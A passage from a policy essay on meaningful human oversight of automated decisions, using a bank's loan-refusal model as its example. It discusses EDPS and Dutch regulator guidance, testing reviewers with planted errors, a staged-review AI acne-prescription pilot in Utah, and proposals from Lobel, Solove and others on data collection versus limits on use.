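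The applicant has to start the process, so the bank must tell her that a model was involved and which facts counted against her. The law can then require the bank to justify its decision. Without such a rule, she would have to disprove a calculation she can't see.

This right is useful because applicants often know facts the bank doesn't. Its greatest weakness is that few people use it. At the 5 per cent appeal rate that Cigna expected, even a perfect appeals process would leave 95 of every 100 wrongful refusals in place. The bank could help more people by using each successful complaint to find similar cases. If one applicant shows that a former employer's payroll mistake caused her missed payments, the bank could search its files for other people with the same employer.

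### What a reviewer needs

Two regulators have tried to fix human oversight instead of replacing it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects several common assumptions, including that people and machines naturally make up for each other's faults. It adopts four conditions from earlier research. A reviewer must have a way to intervene, the information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that suit the role.

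The last condition can determine whether the others have any effect. According to the EDPS, staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme could in theory override its debt notices. Their managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices issued, so many employees processed them without a proper review. A bank that pays its officers by the number of files they close would create the same problem.

Human oversight also fails when the overseers have knowledge but no authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

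The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, turns such conditions into questions for organisations. The main ones concern four things:

- **Authority:** Can reviewers overrule the algorithm in practice, and would they face harsh punishment for a mistake?
- **Time:** How many cases do they assess each day, and does a daily target hurry them?
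- **Information:** Can they see or obtain facts that the algorithm did not use?
- **Competence:** Do they understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its result, and could they decide without it?

The Dutch regulator sets no minimum review time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. If no one person understands both the subject and the algorithm, it suggests using a team. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for starting late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

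Giving reviewers more information can conflict with data minimisation. The Dutch regulator notes that people may find requests for extra details burdensome, and that stricter limits apply to sensitive data. At the bank, an officer should be able to ask for a missing payslip when it could change the result, but she doesn't need routine access to the applicant's full purchase history.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that organisations that answered the consultation wanted more legal explanation, practical examples and clear definitions. Several also asked what legal status the document would have. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the resulting guidelines in July 2025.

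A list of questions doesn't prove that oversight works, and even an organisation with strong reasons to improve can struggle to prove it. In August 2025, more than four years after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet, the Dutch Data Protection Authority (2025) asked for a plan for automated risk selection. It wanted, among other things, a person to intervene meaningfully before anyone suffered significant consequences from being selected. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, acknowledged the regulator's concern that it did not always have such intervention in place or could not yet demonstrate it.

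### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can plant errors to test whether its reviewers notice them. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection. The software occasionally adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a bag, then shows the security officer whether she caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends such tests because people become less vigilant when real errors are rare.

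The bank could do the same with invented applications. Suppose an officer reviews 50 refusals a day, two of them fakes that she should reverse. If she catches 30 of the 40 planted errors she sees over 20 working days, her true detection rate is probably between 60 and 86 per cent. The bank should also plant refusals that are clearly right, because an officer who reversed everything would catch every error.

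An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. That low override rate does not show whether the officers were deferring to the tool or the tool was usually right. Planted test cases would help to show which, though a police force would have to make sure that they never delayed help for a real victim.

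The bank can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Planting errors also probably makes the officer more alert. If the bank's model is wrong in 1 per cent of refusals, two planted errors a day mean that she meets errors about five times as often as she otherwise would. The result may therefore not hold once the tests stop, which is a reason to continue them for as long as the bank relies on her.

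The Dutch regulator suggests that reviewers make some decisions before they see the algorithm's answer, so that the organisation can compare the two. The regulator also suggests mixing randomly chosen people with those the algorithm selected. A fraud investigator who sees only selected people may assume that they are all suspicious, and never learns whom the algorithm missed.

When a system makes too many decisions to review individually, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts reviewing a sample, but warns that this comes too late for anyone already harmed. Reviewers should check a larger share of the decisions that are risky or rated low-confidence, and the organisation should use what they find to correct the system.

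### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah combines several of these ideas by starting with strict human review and relaxing it in stages. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company says is a first in the United States. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

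The physician moves from being in the loop to being over it in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample.

Reaching a certain number of patients is a weak reason to move to the next stage unless the results are good. The table shows what good results would prove and what other evidence should be required.

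| Step | What a clean record would show | What else should be required |
|---|---|---|
| Stop approving each prescription after 100 patients | If none of the AI's choices was seriously wrong, the true rate is probably below 3% | Physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and others judged the disagreements |
| Stop reviewing every decision after 500 patients | If there was still no serious error, the true rate is probably below 0.6% | Follow-up shows few side effects, with no group of patients doing markedly worse |
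| Continue with weekly samples | Little from any one week, but more as the weeks add up | Fixed limits that bring back full review |

For the first step, Utah should count mistakes in the AI's proposals before physicians correct them. If it counted only mistakes in the final prescriptions, a careful physician could make a poor system look safe. A careless physician could also do this by approving everything, so physicians should make some choices independently and be tested with a few planted errors.

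A hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare problems. If one patient in 50 has an allergy that rules out a treatment on the list, only about two of the first 100 will test whether the AI asks about it. The company could add simulated patients with unusual conditions. Acne treatments can take weeks to work, and the 500th patient might arrive before the first patients' results are known, so the second step should wait for those results.

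In the last stage, the sample size determines how quickly a physician would notice a decline. Suppose the AI starts to make serious mistakes in 1 per cent of prescriptions, and the physician checks 50 a week and recognises every mistake. She has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing one in the first week, and about an 87 per cent chance within four weeks. Full review should return after a serious error, and when the company changes the model or adds a drug to the list, because the earlier record belongs to a different system.

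Nolla Health should have to produce this evidence, and the state should decide whether it is good enough. Later review is acceptable here largely because patients can stop using a cream, but the same schedule would be reckless for a drug that could kill someone before the weekly check.

A bank could introduce a new scoring model in similar stages, but it would have more trouble getting evidence of how well the model works. A physician can ask about a patient's skin, whereas the bank has no repayment record for the people it refused.

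### Controlling use instead of collection

Lobel proposes "data maximization" as a counterpart to data minimisation. She wants a duty to collect fuller information when it would clearly make systems less biased, and a right for people to be included. One of her models is how the American agency that enforces equal employment law collects salary data by gender and race.

Such a right needs limits on what happens to the data afterwards. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove argues that privacy law should focus on how organisations use data and on the harm or risk this causes. He mainly criticises the legal category of sensitive data. Organisations can infer someone's health or religion from ordinary records, so a list of sensitive items misses much of the danger.

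A rule limiting use would let a bank keep an applicant's current-account records to run her account, but not search them for payments to a clinic when she applied for a loan. A rule limiting harm would make the bank liable if its model wrongly refused one ethnic group far more often than another without good reason, whatever data it had used. Both rules could cover facts that the bank inferred rather than collected, and both would let it hold ethnic data for an audit.

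Giving up limits on collection would still remove protections that these rules can't replace. Limits on how the bank may use its files don't restrain a thief who copies them. Those limits can also change after people have handed over their data, for example when a new owner buys the bank or a government wants to find members of a minority. Lobel imagines surveillance cameras becoming a friendly presence "under the conditions of democratic trust", but those conditions may end while the recordings still exist.

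Misuse is also harder to detect than collection. Anyone can see that a loan form asks for religion, but an investigator needs access to the system and the skill to examine it to discover that a model has inferred religion from spending. The Dutch tax office used data on nationality for years before the public learned how it was using them. A rule based on harm usually takes effect only after someone has been harmed, and that person may struggle to prove that a particular item of data caused the refusal.

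The burden of proof therefore depends on the rule. Under data minimisation, the bank must show why it needs a piece of data before collecting it. If the law regulated only use or harm, a regulator or applicant would normally have to show what the bank had done wrong. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the bank to record every use and test its results for each group. Even then, the law would need some limit on collection to protect people from data theft and from misuse by later governments.

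### The proposals at the bank

The table applies the main proposals to an applicant whom the bank's model would refuse.

| Proposal | What changes for the applicant | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Right to an automated decision (Lobel) | She can insist on the model, and no officer may override it | Someone, perhaps a regulator, shows that the model beats the officers |
| Right to a well-calibrated decision (Huq) | She can challenge a model built on flawed data | She or a regulator shows that the model falls below the standard |
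| Proof before use (Green, extended to banks) | The model can't affect her until a public body approves it | The bank shows that the model works and that officers can oversee it |
| A defined human role (Crootof and colleagues) | She knows whether the officer can reverse the refusal or only explain it | The bank shows that the officer has the means to do that job |
| Right to contest (Kaminski and Urban) | She learns the reasons and can correct the facts | She raises the error, then the bank justifies its decision |
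| Limits on use and harm | The bank may hold more data about her but may use them only for certain purposes | A regulator shows misuse or harm, unless the law makes the bank keep records |

Several of these rules could apply at once. The bank could prove that its model works before using it, test its officers with planted errors, and still let applicants contest refusals. Even Lobel's ban on overrides is compatible with a right to contest the facts. An applicant could show that a recorded missed payment never happened, and the bank would correct its records and run the model again. But if she wanted the bank to excuse a payment she really had missed, it would need an officer with the power to overrule the model.
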